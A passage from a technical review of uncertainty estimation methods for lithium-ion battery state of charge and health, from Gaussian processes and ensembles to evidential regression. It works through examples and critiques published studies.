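In *Battery State of Charge Estimation Based on Regular/Recurrent Gaussian Process Regression*, Sahinoglu, Pajovic and colleagues (2017) applied the method to SOC, with voltage, current and temperature as inputs. They trained it on a standard city driving profile and tested it on a highway profile, both for a 2 Ah cell that started at 25 °C. The root-mean-square error was 0.76%, and it fell to 0.24% when they added past readings and the previous SOC estimate to the inputs. However, the variance formula treats all inputs as exact, even though the previous SOC estimate is itself uncertain.

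The choice of kernel affected accuracy in another of their tests, in which a cell went through five identical cycles at a very high current. The squared exponential kernel had a root-mean-square error of 1.54% and a largest error of 4.85%. An earlier study got lower errors on the same data, 1.06% and 2.77%, with a kernel designed for repeating patterns. That kernel suits identical cycles but probably not the varied cycles of a car. The squared exponential kernel also assumes smoothness, which a knee in the ageing curve can violate.

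The fitted length scales help show which inputs matter, because the output changes quickly with an input that has a short length scale. On simulated data, Sahinoglu and colleagues found length scales of 1.1 for voltage, 278 for current and 110 for temperature, and concluded that temperature mattered more than current. If the inputs were in amps and degrees, this ranking is doubtful, because a 100 A swing in current is about 36% of its length scale, while a 4 °C change in temperature is only about 4%.

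They also report that the 95% intervals contained the true SOC in all cases, and take this to confirm their accuracy. But a calibrated 95% interval should miss about one value in twenty. Thousands of consecutive readings without a miss suggest that the intervals were too wide, or that each run provided very few independent tests. None of the runs used an aged cell.

### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that training normally fixes. It starts from a prior distribution $p(w)$ and updates it with the training data $D$:

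$$p(w\mid D) \propto p(D\mid w)\,p(w), \qquad p(y\mid x,D) = \int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw$$

The second formula averages the outputs of all possible networks, each weighted by how well it agrees with the data and the prior.

For example, suppose a model with one weight, $w$, predicts that SOH falls by $w$ points for each milliohm of added resistance, and training leaves $w$ with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. For a cell whose resistance has risen by 0.5 milliohms, the estimate is 95% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. For a rise of 3 milliohms, it is 70% with a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard deviation grows in proportion to the added resistance. If capacity falls faster after a knee, no single value of $w$ fits both sides of the knee, and the standard deviation does not account for the resulting error.

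For a real network the integral is far too large to compute. Variational inference replaces the exact distribution with a simpler one, $q(w)$, which usually gives each weight its own independent bell curve. Training then adjusts the centres and widths of these curves to maximise

$$E_q[\log p(D\mid w)] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr)$$

The first term favours weights that fit the data. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises distance from the prior and stops the curves from collapsing to single points. To make an estimate, the software draws a set of weights from $q$, runs the network, and repeats this perhaps 50 times. The mean of the outputs is the estimate, and their variance is the epistemic uncertainty.

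Treating the weights as independent often makes $q$ too narrow. If two weights have a true correlation of 0.9, the best independent approximation gives each one a standard deviation 44% as large as it should be. An estimate that depends mainly on one of those weights gets an interval less than half the right width.

Overconfidence of this sort may explain the results in *Towards a Probabilistic Fusion Approach for Robust Battery Prognostics* (Alcibar, Aizpurua and Zugasti, 2024). The study used Bayesian convolutional networks, which apply small filters along a series of measurements, to predict capacity one cycle ahead for four NASA laboratory cells, with each cell serving in turn as the test cell. On cell 18, a single network trained on the other three cells had a negative log-likelihood of 9.03 and a root-mean-square error of about 0.036 Ah. If the network's predicted standard deviation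 was roughly constant, these figures imply that it was near 0.007 Ah, a fifth of the typical error.

Alcibar and colleagues then trained three networks, each on a different pair of the remaining cells, and averaged their distributions with weights chosen to maximise the likelihood. The score on cell 18 improved to −1.93, although the root-mean-square error fell only to about 0.032 Ah. The best possible score with errors of that size and a constant standard deviation is −2.03, so the uncertainty was now close to the right size on average. Scores also improved on the other three cells.

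The results depended heavily on the choice of training cells. On cell 5, the network trained on cells 6 and 18 scored 19.4, while the one trained on cells 7 and 18 scored −2.08, almost as good as the combination's −2.10. The task was also easier than estimation in a car, because the cells discharged at a constant 2 A and the inputs included time, so a network could nearly work out the capacity by multiplying current by time. A single Bayesian network was still very overconfident, which is a reason to test the method's intervals before trusting them.

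### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, which reduces the network's reliance on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same readings through the network many times, and use the spread of the outputs as the epistemic uncertainty. The method is popular because it works with almost any network that already uses dropout. Under certain assumptions, it approximates a Bayesian neural network.

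The spread depends directly on the dropout rate. Suppose the final SOC estimate is a sum of contributions $a_i$ from hidden units. Dropout removes each unit with probability $\rho$ and scales up the survivors so that the average stays the same. The variance of the output is then

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\sum_i a_i^2$$

If ten units contribute 6 points each to an estimate of 60%, the standard deviation is 1.9 points at a dropout rate of 1%, 6.3 points at 10% and 9.5 points at 20%. If a hundred units contribute 0.6 points each, the standard deviation at a 10% rate is only 2.0 points. More training data affects the spread only by changing these contributions, and it may not bring the spread to the right size. An engineer therefore has to choose the dropout rate by testing the resulting intervals.

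*A Hybrid Probabilistic Battery Health Management Approach for Robust Inspection Drone Operations* (Alcibar, Aizpurua and colleagues, 2024) predicts the voltage of an inspection drone's battery during discharge, which the drone can measure, rather than its SOC. A physical model calculates the voltage from the current, and a convolutional network with dropout estimates the physical model's remaining error. The data came from 33 real flights around offshore wind turbines, 25 for training and eight for testing. Over the test flights, the average CRPS was 0.023 V, against 0.027 V for the best of three simpler methods.

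For one flight, number 73, they varied the dropout rate:

| Dropout rate | Calibration error | Average standard deviation | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.05 V | 0.018 V |
| 5% | 0.09 | 0.09 V | 0.027 V |
| 10% | 0.24 | 0.18 V | 0.048 V |
| 15% | 0.28 | 0.21 V | 0.050 V |
| 20% | 0.29 | 0.23 V | 0.056 V |

Lower is better in the last three columns, so every increase in the rate made the results worse. But Alcibar and colleagues describe the rising figures as improvements and say they chose a rate of 10% as a compromise. In their main comparison, flight 73 has a CRPS of 0.023 V, less than half the 0.048 V in the table for a 10% rate. The main results fit a rate between 1% and 5% much better.

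They also found that epistemic uncertainty exceeded aleatoric uncertainty on this flight, and suggested collecting more training data or improving the model's calibration. Because the dropout rate affects the estimate of epistemic uncertainty, a different rate might have reversed the comparison. Anyone using dropout to decide whether a project needs more data or better sensors faces the same problem.

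The intervals contained 94.8% to 100% of the measured voltages on each test flight. The study uses this share as an index of battery health, on the assumption that a degraded battery's voltage will leave the range expected of a healthy one. But the index also depends on the estimator. For flight 85, it was 0.95 with dropout and 0.07 with quantile gradient boosting, one of the simpler methods.

### Deep ensembles and the variance split

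A deep ensemble consists of several networks that engineers train separately on the same task, each from different random starting weights and with the examples in a different order. Each network usually has two outputs, a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$. The ensemble treats the $M$ networks as equally likely to be right, so its predictive distribution is the average of theirs. The mean and variance of that distribution are

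$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m, \qquad \sigma^2_{total} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2}_{\text{mean predicted variance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \bar{\mu})^2}_{\text{variance of the means}}$$

Suppose three networks estimate the SOC of the same battery at 25 °C, a familiar temperature, as 58%, 61% and 64%, with standard deviations of 2, 2 and 3 points. The mean is 61%. The mean predicted variance is $(4+4+9)/3 = 5.7$, and the variance of the means is $(9+0+9)/3 = 6.0$. The total is 11.7, a standard deviation of 3.4 points. At −10 °C, which the training data did not include, the same networks might disagree much more:

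| Temperature | Three estimates of SOC | Mean predicted variance | Variance of the means | Total standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 58%, 61%, 64% | 5.7 | 6.0 | 3.4 points |
| −10 °C | 48%, 61%, 74% | 5.7 | 112.7 | 10.9 points |

In the cold, each network still predicts a standard deviation of 2 or 3 points, as it did before, so only the disagreement between the networks shows that their estimates have become less reliable.

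Engineers usually call the average of the predicted variances aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of the predicted means epistemic uncertainty, as the drone study does for its dropout passes. Landwehr, Hoher and Reuter reverse these labels in *Aging States Estimation and Monitoring Strategies of Li-Ion Batteries*. Their ensemble has one Gaussian process for each training cell and estimates SOH from five features of the charging curve. On eight laboratory cells that all aged at 40 °C, its normalised mean absolute error was 1.3%.

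The labels are reversed because they depend on how the members of an ensemble differ. When all the networks are trained on the same data, differences between their predictions reflect gaps in those data, so this uncertainty is epistemic. In the ensemble of Landwehr and colleagues, each Gaussian process is trained on a different cell, and the predictions differ because the cells age differently. Training on more cells would not reduce that variation. The variance each Gaussian process predicts, however, includes its uncertainty far from its training examples, which more data could reduce. A reader comparing two studies should therefore check their formulas.

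Ensembles underestimate uncertainty when all the networks make the same mistake. In an earlier example, a fleet's true average SOH was 80%, but an estimator trained on younger cells returned 87.5% on average. Three networks trained on those younger cells could return 87.2%, 87.5% and 87.8%. The variance of their means would be only 0.06, even though the ensemble's estimate would be 7.5 points too high. Different random starts cannot make up for data missing from every network's training set. The disagreement is also a rough measurement when there are only a few networks. With five, the standard deviation of their means is itself uncertain by about 35%.

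*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction of Battery Energy Consumption for Hybrid Electric Vehicles* (Khiari and Olaverri-Monreal, 2022) tested an ensemble of five networks on six trips in one hybrid car, two in October and four in December. On five trips, the estimated SOC stayed within about 5 points of the value from the car's own battery system, which is also an estimate. On the sixth, the errors were larger, and the ensemble appropriately gave larger standard deviations. The paper does not report coverage.

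Their evidence for the ensemble is weaker. They trained some networks on squared error and others on the negative log-likelihood, and preferred the log-likelihood because its scores were smaller numbers than the root-mean-square errors. The two scores have different units, so comparing them doesn't show which training method is better. In a test with an artificial curve, the ensemble's intervals widened outside the training range, but a single network's intervals widened more.

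### Ensembles against Gaussian processes

The most informative direct comparison is *Machine learning pipeline for battery state-of-health estimation* (Roman, Saxena and colleagues, 2021). They estimated the capacity of 179 cells from short segments of the charging curve, training separate models for three groups of cells. They used random forests to select the most useful features for each group, from 30 candidates in the first two groups and 18 in the third. The ensemble's networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of nine and four units when there were 18 inputs.

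Roman and colleagues also recalibrated every method with isotonic regression, which replaces each stated probability with the frequency actually observed at that level. If the 95% intervals contain 90% of the true values, for instance, they become the new 90% intervals. After this correction, the results for nominal 90% intervals were:

| Group | Gaussian process: error | Gaussian process: coverage | Ensemble: error | Ensemble: coverage |
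|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 cells, mixed designs and discharge patterns | 4.5% | 83.6% | 4.3% | 86.3% |
| 124 fast-charged LFP cells | 1.9% | 93.1% | 0.45% | 91.0% |
| 8 cells on a simulated driving profile | 0.65% | 42.4% | 0.39% | 91.2% |

The errors are root-mean-square errors relative to the true capacity. The ensemble was more accurate in all three groups, and its coverage stayed within four percentage points of 90%. The Gaussian process had its smallest error in the third group, but its intervals there missed more than half the true values, so a small error does not imply good intervals. Recalibration did not fix the Gaussian process's intervals.

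This doesn't settle which method is better. The third group had only four test cells. Roman and colleagues also used a standard kernel without trying others, so a poor kernel may explain the low coverage. The ensemble's averages also hide differences between cells, and its coverage was 71% for one of the fast-charged cells.

A random forest was often the most accurate method in this study, but its coverage was 54.7% in the first group and 79.7% in the second. Roman and colleagues suspect that the way they calculated its variance is the cause. Their method estimates how much the forest's average output would change with a different training sample, but leaves out the scatter of individual batteries around that average. Lim and Wong's printed formula has a similar fault, because it gives the uncertainty of an average output.

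More recently, Lin, Xiao and colleagues (2026) combined a Bayesian network, an ensemble and another small network in *State of Health Estimation for Battery Packs*, and tested the combination on electric vehicle battery packs. They calculated features from individual cells to capture the differences within a pack. The abstract reports an error below 1% and describes the uncertainty as reliable, but gives no coverage figure.

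Lin and colleagues calibrate their intervals with a version of temperature scaling, a method unrelated to battery temperature. For estimates like these, the engineer usually multiplies every standard deviation by the same factor, chosen on held-out data. If the 90% intervals are too narrow by a third, a factor of 1.5 corrects them on average. One factor can't correct intervals that are too wide at 25 °C and too narrow at −10 °C, because it either widens them all or narrows them all. The network must still produce larger standard deviations for inputs with less certain estimates.

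### Generative models

A generative model produces random samples that resemble its training data. For batteries, the samples are usually whole curves of SOH against time, so the published tests concern forecasts. Generative models are still useful here because their intervals come directly from the spread of the samples, without assuming a bell curve.

Eivazi, Sharaawy and colleagues (2026), in *FlowBatt*, use a technique called flow matching. In training, they take a real ageing curve $x_1$ and a curve of pure noise $x_0$, and mix them in a random proportion $t$:

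$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

A network receives $x_t$, $t$ and data from the cell's first 20 or 100 cycles, and learns to estimate the direction $x_1 - x_0$ from the noise to the real curve. To make a forecast, the software starts with new noise and moves in small steps along the network's estimated directions from $t=0$ to $t=1$. Repeating this with different noise produces different plausible curves. The middle 90% of their values at each cycle forms the interval.

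The FlowBatt tests used five benchmark data sets. MATR-1, MATR-2 and HUST contain LFP cells, while the two MIX sets combine several other chemistries and temperatures.

| | MATR-1 | MATR-2 | HUST | MIX-20 | MIX-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error (points) | 0.87 | 1.77 | 2.10 | 0.88 | 1.41 |
| Coverage, 10 samples | 86.0% | 67.0% | 65.0% | 83.6% | 81.7% |
| Coverage, 500 samples | 88.4% | 70.2% | 72.8% | 87.4% | 86.3% |
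| Average width, 500 samples (points) | 0.38 | 0.52 | 1.65 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The nominal 90% intervals covered between 65.0% and 88.4% of the true values. Ten samples are too few for a 90% interval, because even with a perfect generator, the lowest and highest of ten samples enclose a new value only 82% of the time. But on MATR-2 and HUST, coverage stayed far below 90% even with 500 samples, so the generated curves themselves were too similar. Raising the nominal level to 95% increased coverage on HUST only from 72.8% to 76.1%.

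The better results also call for some caution. On MATR-1, the average interval extends 0.19 points on each side, but the root-mean-square error is 0.87 points. If the errors followed a bell curve and the intervals all had the same width, they would cover about 17% of the values, but they cover 88%. Most errors must therefore be tiny and a few very large, perhaps because the knee is harder to predict than early ageing. Eivazi and colleagues also pad each curve with a constant 70% after SOH falls below that level. If the coverage counts the padded part, it includes many points that are trivial to predict.

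*Conditional Diffusion Modeling with Attention for Probabilistic Battery Capacity Prediction* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) forecasts the weekly battery capacity of 20 real cars with a diffusion model, which removes noise from a random curve over 700 steps. The model generates 40 curves for each forecast, and their mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations gives a 95% interval. The intervals had about 93% coverage and an average width of 3.74% of capacity. The forecasts had a root-mean-square error of 1.14%.

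They report about the same coverage for two conventional recurrent models, whose intervals were 5.36% and 6.40% wide, and conclude that the diffusion model is more precise at equal reliability. The similar coverage is hard to reconcile with the models' errors. The widest intervals extend 2.4 times their model's root-mean-square error on each side, which would give about 98% coverage if the errors were normally distributed. Some of the extra width may therefore have increased coverage.

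The "true" capacities are also estimates. Jiang and colleagues divided the charge delivered in each charging session by the change in SOC that the car reported, then averaged the results over a week and smoothed out outliers. Any error in the car's SOC passes into the reference value, so the 93% measures how often the intervals contained a capacity derived from the car's own data, not the capacity that a laboratory would have measured.

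### Networks combined with a Kalman filter

A network that supplies a variance can take the place of the voltage measurement in a Kalman filter. The filter predicts SOC by coulomb counting, with variance $P^-$. It then treats the network's estimate $z$ as a direct measurement of SOC, and the network's variance $s^2$ as the measurement noise:

$$K = \frac{P^-}{P^- + s^2}, \qquad \hat{x}^+ = \hat{x}^- + K(z - \hat{x}^-), \qquad P^+ = (1-K)P^-$$

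Suppose the count gives 60% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the network gives 66% with a standard deviation of 4 points. The gain is $9/(9+16) = 0.36$, so the new estimate is 62.2% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the network's standard deviation were 1 point, the gain would be 0.9 and the estimate 65.4%. The filter automatically gives the count more weight when the network's standard deviation is large, for example in the flat part of the LFP voltage curve.

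The filter assumes that each measurement's error is independent of the last. That is roughly true of random sensor noise but not of a network's errors. If a network reads the last 100 seconds of data every second, consecutive windows share 99 of their 100 readings. The temperature, the age of the cell and the network's weights also stay the same from one second to the next. If the estimate is 4 points too high now, it will probably be about 4 points too high a minute later.

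The effect on the stated uncertainty is severe. Take the network with a standard deviation of 4 points, and let the filter use 100 successive estimates, ignoring the small errors that counting adds in that time. If the errors were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and the filter would state about that figure. If all 100 estimates share the same error, averaging does not reduce it:

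| After 100 network estimates with a shared error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Stated by the filter | 0.4 points |
| Actual, for the filter's estimate | 3.9 points |
| Achievable with the correct assumption | 2.4 points |

The filter's 90% intervals would contain the true SOC only 13% of the time. The filter's estimate is also worse than the count alone, which had a standard deviation of 3 points, because the filter has almost entirely replaced the count with the network's biased value. This would happen even if the network's own intervals were perfectly calibrated, because calibrating single estimates does not make successive errors independent.

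Combining networks and filters can still improve accuracy. Sahinoglu and colleagues mention an early method that used an unscented Kalman filter to refine a network's SOC estimates. This can remove rapid fluctuations but not a lasting error. *Experimental Validation and Robustness Analysis of a Hybrid EKF–Neural Network Framework*, Khasankhonov's master's thesis from the Polytechnic University of Turin, reverses the order. An extended Kalman filter first estimates the SOC of an LFP cell, and a recurrent network then learns to correct the filter's remaining error. On other cycles of the same cell, the corrected estimate had a consistently lower root-mean-square error than the filter alone. Because the network's correction comes after the filter, it doesn't feed correlated errors back into the filter. But the filter's variance describes the estimate before the correction, so the corrected estimate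 needs a separate uncertainty.

If the network's estimate goes into the filter, an engineer can add the network's lasting error to the filter as another unknown, as Zhao and colleagues did for a sensor offset. In the example, the stated standard deviation would settle at 2.4 points however many estimates arrived, because 100 estimates with the same error contain no more information than one. Using the network less often is simpler, but errors from cold weather can last for a whole drive, and errors from ageing can last for years.

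The usual check on a filter can miss an error shared by the network's successive estimates. Bolay and colleagues watched for large corrections as a sign that their model no longer fitted. With a shared error, however, the filter's estimate soon moves to the network's biased value, and the corrections become very small. Corrections that are too small are therefore also a warning sign. If the network's stated standard deviation is 4 points but its successive estimates differ from the filter's by only a few tenths of a point, the errors in those estimates are almost certainly not independent.

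## Can a single network pass supply the uncertainty?

An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation as one network, and Monte Carlo dropout may need 50 passes for each estimate. Four other methods need only one pass, but each provides less information about uncertainty. Mean-variance networks and quantile regression learn how widely the true values scatter in the training data, and their intervals may not widen for an unfamiliar battery. Evidential regression adds a value for epistemic uncertainty, but training does not properly determine its size. Orthonormal certificates detect unfamiliar inputs but do not give an interval.

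### Mean-variance networks

A mean-variance network has two outputs, a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. Engineers train it by minimising a score introduced earlier, the negative log-likelihood of a bell curve:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The first term penalises large variances, and the second penalises errors that are large for the stated variance. Take a group of training examples with similar readings and an average squared error of $e^2$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma^2$ to zero gives

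$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{e^2}{2\sigma^4} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sigma^2 = e^2$$

The best variance is therefore the average squared error for readings of that kind. If typical errors are 1 point at 25 °C and 3 points at −10 °C, the network can learn both figures, provided the training data cover both temperatures. A single scaling factor for all intervals can't learn a separate figure for each temperature.

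The bell curve limits the kinds of uncertainty the network can represent. For readings that occur equally often in cells at 40% and at 60% SOC, the network learns a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points. The 90% interval, 33.6% to 66.4%, contains the SOC of every cell, but the 50% interval, 43.3% to 56.7%, contains none of them.

The variance also affects how well the network learns the mean. The slope of the loss with respect to $\mu$ is $(\mu-y)/\sigma^2$, so an error has one-hundredth as much influence on the mean when the predicted standard deviation is 10 points as when it is 1 point. If the network assigns a large variance to a few badly aged cells early in training, it may never learn to estimate them well. Overfitting, in contrast, makes the predicted variance too small. If errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 points on the training cells and 1.5 points on new ones,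 the nominal 90% intervals contain the true value for only about 42% of the new cells.

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019) point out in *Deep Evidential Regression* that this loss captures aleatoric but not epistemic uncertainty. More data of the same kind would not help. In the earlier example of an ageing fleet, a network with unlimited data from young cells would learn the correct intervals for them, but it could give equally narrow intervals for the old cells and miss the true values for nearly all of them.

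### Quantile regression

Quantile regression drops the bell curve and trains the network to output a chosen quantile $q$ directly. For the quantile at level $\tau$, the pinball loss is

$$\ell_\tau(y,q) = \begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q\end{cases}$$

At $\tau = 0.1$, the loss grows by 0.1 for each point the output is too low and by 0.9 for each point it is too high. The expected loss has the same form as the controller's expected cost in the second section, with $c_u = \tau$ and $c_o = 1-\tau$. The slope of the expected loss at output $q$ is $F(q) - \tau$, where $F(q)$ is the probability that the true value lies below $q$, so the loss is lowest at the $\tau$ quantile. If overestimates are ten times as harmful as underestimates, a network trained at $\tau = 1/11$ outputs the value the controller should use.

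An interval needs at least two quantiles, such as 5% and 95%. Networks trained separately for each level can produce inconsistent estimates, such as a 20% quantile of 82% SOH and a 30% quantile of 80%. Quantiles cannot cross like this in a probability distribution. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz (2018), in *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning*, proposed simultaneous quantile regression, in which one network receives the quantile level $\tau$ as an additional input. Training draws a new random level between 0 and 1 for each example and applies the pinball loss at that level. The trained network can then estimate any quantile. Training one network for all levels greatly reduces crossing but does not rule it out.

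With a single network for all quantile levels, the operator of a grid battery could use the 9% quantile in one hour and the 30% quantile in the next, as prices change, without retraining. The method can also represent the cells at 40% or 60% SOC, because its output can jump from 40% to 60% as $\tau$ passes one half. Averaged over all levels, the pinball loss is half the CRPS, so training minimises a proper score.

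Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz compared 95% intervals from six methods on eight data sets, none about batteries. Only their own method, simultaneous quantile regression, and a mean-variance network gave acceptable coverage on all eight. They describe their method's intervals as the narrowest overall, but the advantage over the mean-variance network is modest. Their intervals were narrower on five data sets, equally wide on one and wider on two. Coverage was 92% to 95% for quantile regression and 93% to 96% for the mean-variance network. Quantile regression does not assume a bell curve, which may matter more for LFP cells, where one voltage can correspond to very different states of charge.

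Quantile regression is least reliable at extreme quantiles, where there is little data. Of 1,000 independent training examples, only about ten lie below the 1% quantile, and the thousands of cycles in a typical battery data set are not independent because they come from a few dozen cells. Like the mean-variance loss, the pinball loss does not constrain the output for readings absent from the training data. A conformal correction, the subject of the next section, can repair average coverage but does not by itself supply the missing information about those readings.

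### Orthonormal certificates

Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz proposed a separate check for unfamiliar inputs. Just before its output, a trained network reduces each input to a list of internal features, $\phi(x)$. An engineer freezes the network and adds a linear layer $C$, whose outputs are the certificates. Training adjusts only this layer, to make its outputs zero on the training data:

$$\min_C\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\bigl(C^T\phi(x_i),\,0\bigr) + \lambda\,\lVert C^TC - I\rVert, \qquad u(x) = \lVert C^T\phi(x)\rVert^2$$

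Without the second term, the layer could output zero for every input by setting all its weights to zero. The penalty keeps the certificates *orthonormal*, meaning perpendicular to each other and of unit length. The score $u(x)$ should then be near zero for familiar inputs and larger for others.

Suppose a network has two features, one that follows the rise in resistance and one that follows the loss of capacity, and that the two are always equal in the training cells. The best single certificate is their difference divided by $\sqrt{2}$:

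| Cell | Features | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical training cell | 3, 3 | 0 |
| Lost capacity with little rise in resistance | 1, 3 | 2 |
| Aged twice as far, in the usual way | 6, 6 | 0 |

The certificate detects the cell that aged by a different path, but not the one that aged further than any training cell. Certificates trained with a squared loss find the directions in which the training features vary least, so they miss a shift along a direction in which those features already vary. They also miss any difference that the network discards before its last layer. For example, cold and warm cells that produce the same features get the same score.

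The strength of the penalty also matters. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz used as many certificates as features. If the certificates were all exactly orthonormal, the score would be the squared length of the feature vector, so the method relies on training to violate the constraint in a few directions. In their tests on images, the results were stable for any $\lambda$ above 1. They trained networks on five classes of image and used the score to distinguish those classes from five others. The score ranked an unfamiliar image above a familiar one 83% to 95% of the time, depending on the data set, and 90% on average. The entropy of the network's class probabilities, a much simpler measure, averaged 87%.

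### Quantiles and certificates on 46 LFP cells

Bogaert and de Pater (2026), in *Estimating the Battery State of Health with Quantified Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, combined the two methods to estimate capacity. Their data came from 46 LFP cells of 1.1 Ah, which the Toyota Research Institute had fast-charged and discharged at 30 °C until they wore out. A recurrent network used the voltage and current during a charge to estimate the capacity at the next discharge. Bogaert and de Pater randomly assigned whole cells, 32 to training, 7 to validation and 7 to testing, which avoids leakage between cycles of the same cell.

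The median estimate had a root-mean-square error of 0.00343 Ah (0.00323 Ah in the paper's conclusion), about 0.3% of the nominal capacity, and an average error of 0.00231 Ah. The calibration curve was close to ideal and slightly cautious at most levels. At the 99% level, however, the estimator was overconfident, because the true capacity fell below the stated lower bound in more than 1% of cases. Bogaert and de Pater consider this undesirable, because operators of safety-critical batteries would plan with these bounds. Seven cells are too few to confirm 99% coverage, since even a result with no misses across seven independent cells would establish only that coverage is at least 65%.

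The pooled curve also doesn't show that the intervals were more reliable for some cells than for others. For cell 5, the intervals were very narrow and contained the true capacity for most of the cell's life. For cell 29, the network slightly overestimated the capacity throughout, and the true value sometimes fell outside the equally narrow 98% interval.

Near the end of life, the median estimate was too high for every test cell. Charging usually takes less time as a cell loses capacity, and the network may have learned to rely on this pattern. In the last cycles, the charging time rises again because the cell reaches its voltage limit early and the charger reduces the current. Only 1.5% of the training samples showed this reversal.

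Bogaert and de Pater set the certificates' warning threshold at the 95th percentile of the training scores. None of the test cells triggered a warning in the first 90% of its life, not even cell 29, whose estimates were consistently too high. In the last 10%, an average of 36% of samples triggered one, which fits the lower accuracy there, but they do not report how many of the large errors passed without a warning. The unusual charging times are easy to measure, so a simple check on them might work equally well. Bogaert and de Pater left comparisons with other methods to future work.

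Their second test separates the two kinds of uncertainty more clearly. They trained the network on only the first 60% of each training cell's cycles, then estimated the capacity of test cells over their whole lives. A network in use might face similarly unfamiliar aging if an operator kept batteries in service longer than planned. They show the result only for cell 5, where the estimates stayed accurate well beyond the 60% point but worsened after roughly 900 cycles, close to the end of the cell's life. The quantile intervals remained narrow, while the certificate score clearly rose.

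In the first test, the quantile intervals widened near the end of life because the training data included some worn-out cells. Without those cells, the intervals no longer widened. One cell is weak evidence for the certificates, but the quantile result is what one would expect from the pinball loss.

The certificate score has no units, so it can't be added to an interval. It can only trigger a response such as a manual inspection or a larger safety margin. With a threshold at the 95th percentile, about one familiar sample in twenty would also trigger that response. A car that charges every day would produce about 18 false warnings a year.

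### Evidential regression

Evidential regression aims to supply an interval and both kinds of uncertainty in the same pass. Amini and colleagues start from the bell curve of a mean-variance network but treat its mean and variance as unknown. The network outputs four numbers, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which define a distribution over them called the Normal-Inverse-Gamma:

$$y \sim N(\mu,\sigma^2), \qquad \mu \sim N(\gamma,\,\sigma^2/\nu), \qquad \sigma^2 \sim \Gamma^{-1}(\alpha,\beta)$$

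The estimate and the two uncertainties follow from these outputs:

$$\text{estimate} = \gamma, \qquad \text{aleatoric variance} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad \text{epistemic variance} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

One can think of $\nu$ as the number of imaginary measurements that support the mean. If an SOC estimator outputs $\gamma = 61$, $\nu = 4$, $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 18$, the estimate is 61%, with an aleatoric standard deviation of 3 points (variance 9) and an epistemic standard deviation of 1.5 points (variance 2.25).

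Training compares the true value with the distribution that results from averaging over all possible means and variances. This is a Student's t-distribution, a bell shape with heavier tails. The loss is

$$L = -\ln \mathrm{St}\!\left(y;\;\gamma,\;\frac{\beta(1+\nu)}{\nu\alpha},\;2\alpha\right) + \lambda\,|y-\gamma|\,(2\nu+\alpha)$$

The three quantities after $y$ are the centre, the squared width and the number that sets the weight of the tails. The second term penalises high evidence when the network's estimate is wrong. Amini and colleagues hoped that this penalty would raise the epistemic uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs without training on any. Their method matched or beat dropout and ensembles on negative log-likelihood on nine standard data sets.

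That result tests the total uncertainty but not the split between its two parts. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, showed that the data cannot determine the split, because $\nu$ and $\beta$ enter the t-distribution only through the combination $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$. In the example above, with $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ unchanged, these outputs all give the same predictive distribution:

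| $\nu$ | $\beta$ | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total | Penalty factor $2\nu+\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 3.0 points | 1.5 points | 3.4 points | 11.0 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 1.5 points | 3.0 points | 3.4 points | 3.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.3 points | 3.3 points | 3.4 points | 3.0 |

SOC measurements cannot show which row is right. The penalty is lowest for the smallest $\nu$ regardless of the data, so complete minimisation would label almost all the uncertainty epistemic.

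In practice, training stops well before that point. Meinert and colleagues trained 50 networks on 1,000 points from a simple curve with a noise standard deviation of 3. The total width was close to 3, but the aleatoric part was only about 0.7. The epistemic part depended mainly on how quickly the estimate had converged in each region early in training. It was still large outside the range of the training data, as Amini and colleagues had found, but its value had no statistical meaning.

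Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compared evidential uncertainty with a directly measured reference, the spread of outputs from 100 ordinary networks, each trained on a different data set from the same simulated source. The evidential estimates differed substantially from this spread, especially where there were no training data. Networks trained with a loss like that of Amini and colleagues, but without the penalty, could also give very different results when retrained on the same data from different starting weights. The penalty reduced this variation, but its weight $\lambda$ then set a total "uncertainty budget" for the training examples. Changing $\lambda$ therefore changes the stated epistemic uncertainty without adding any information about the battery.

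Other critics examined related losses. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) does not analyse the loss of Amini and colleagues, but it cites Meinert and colleagues and attributes the method's success to a probable side effect of the optimisation. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) adds that the supposed epistemic uncertainty may remain even with unlimited data, although by definition it should vanish.

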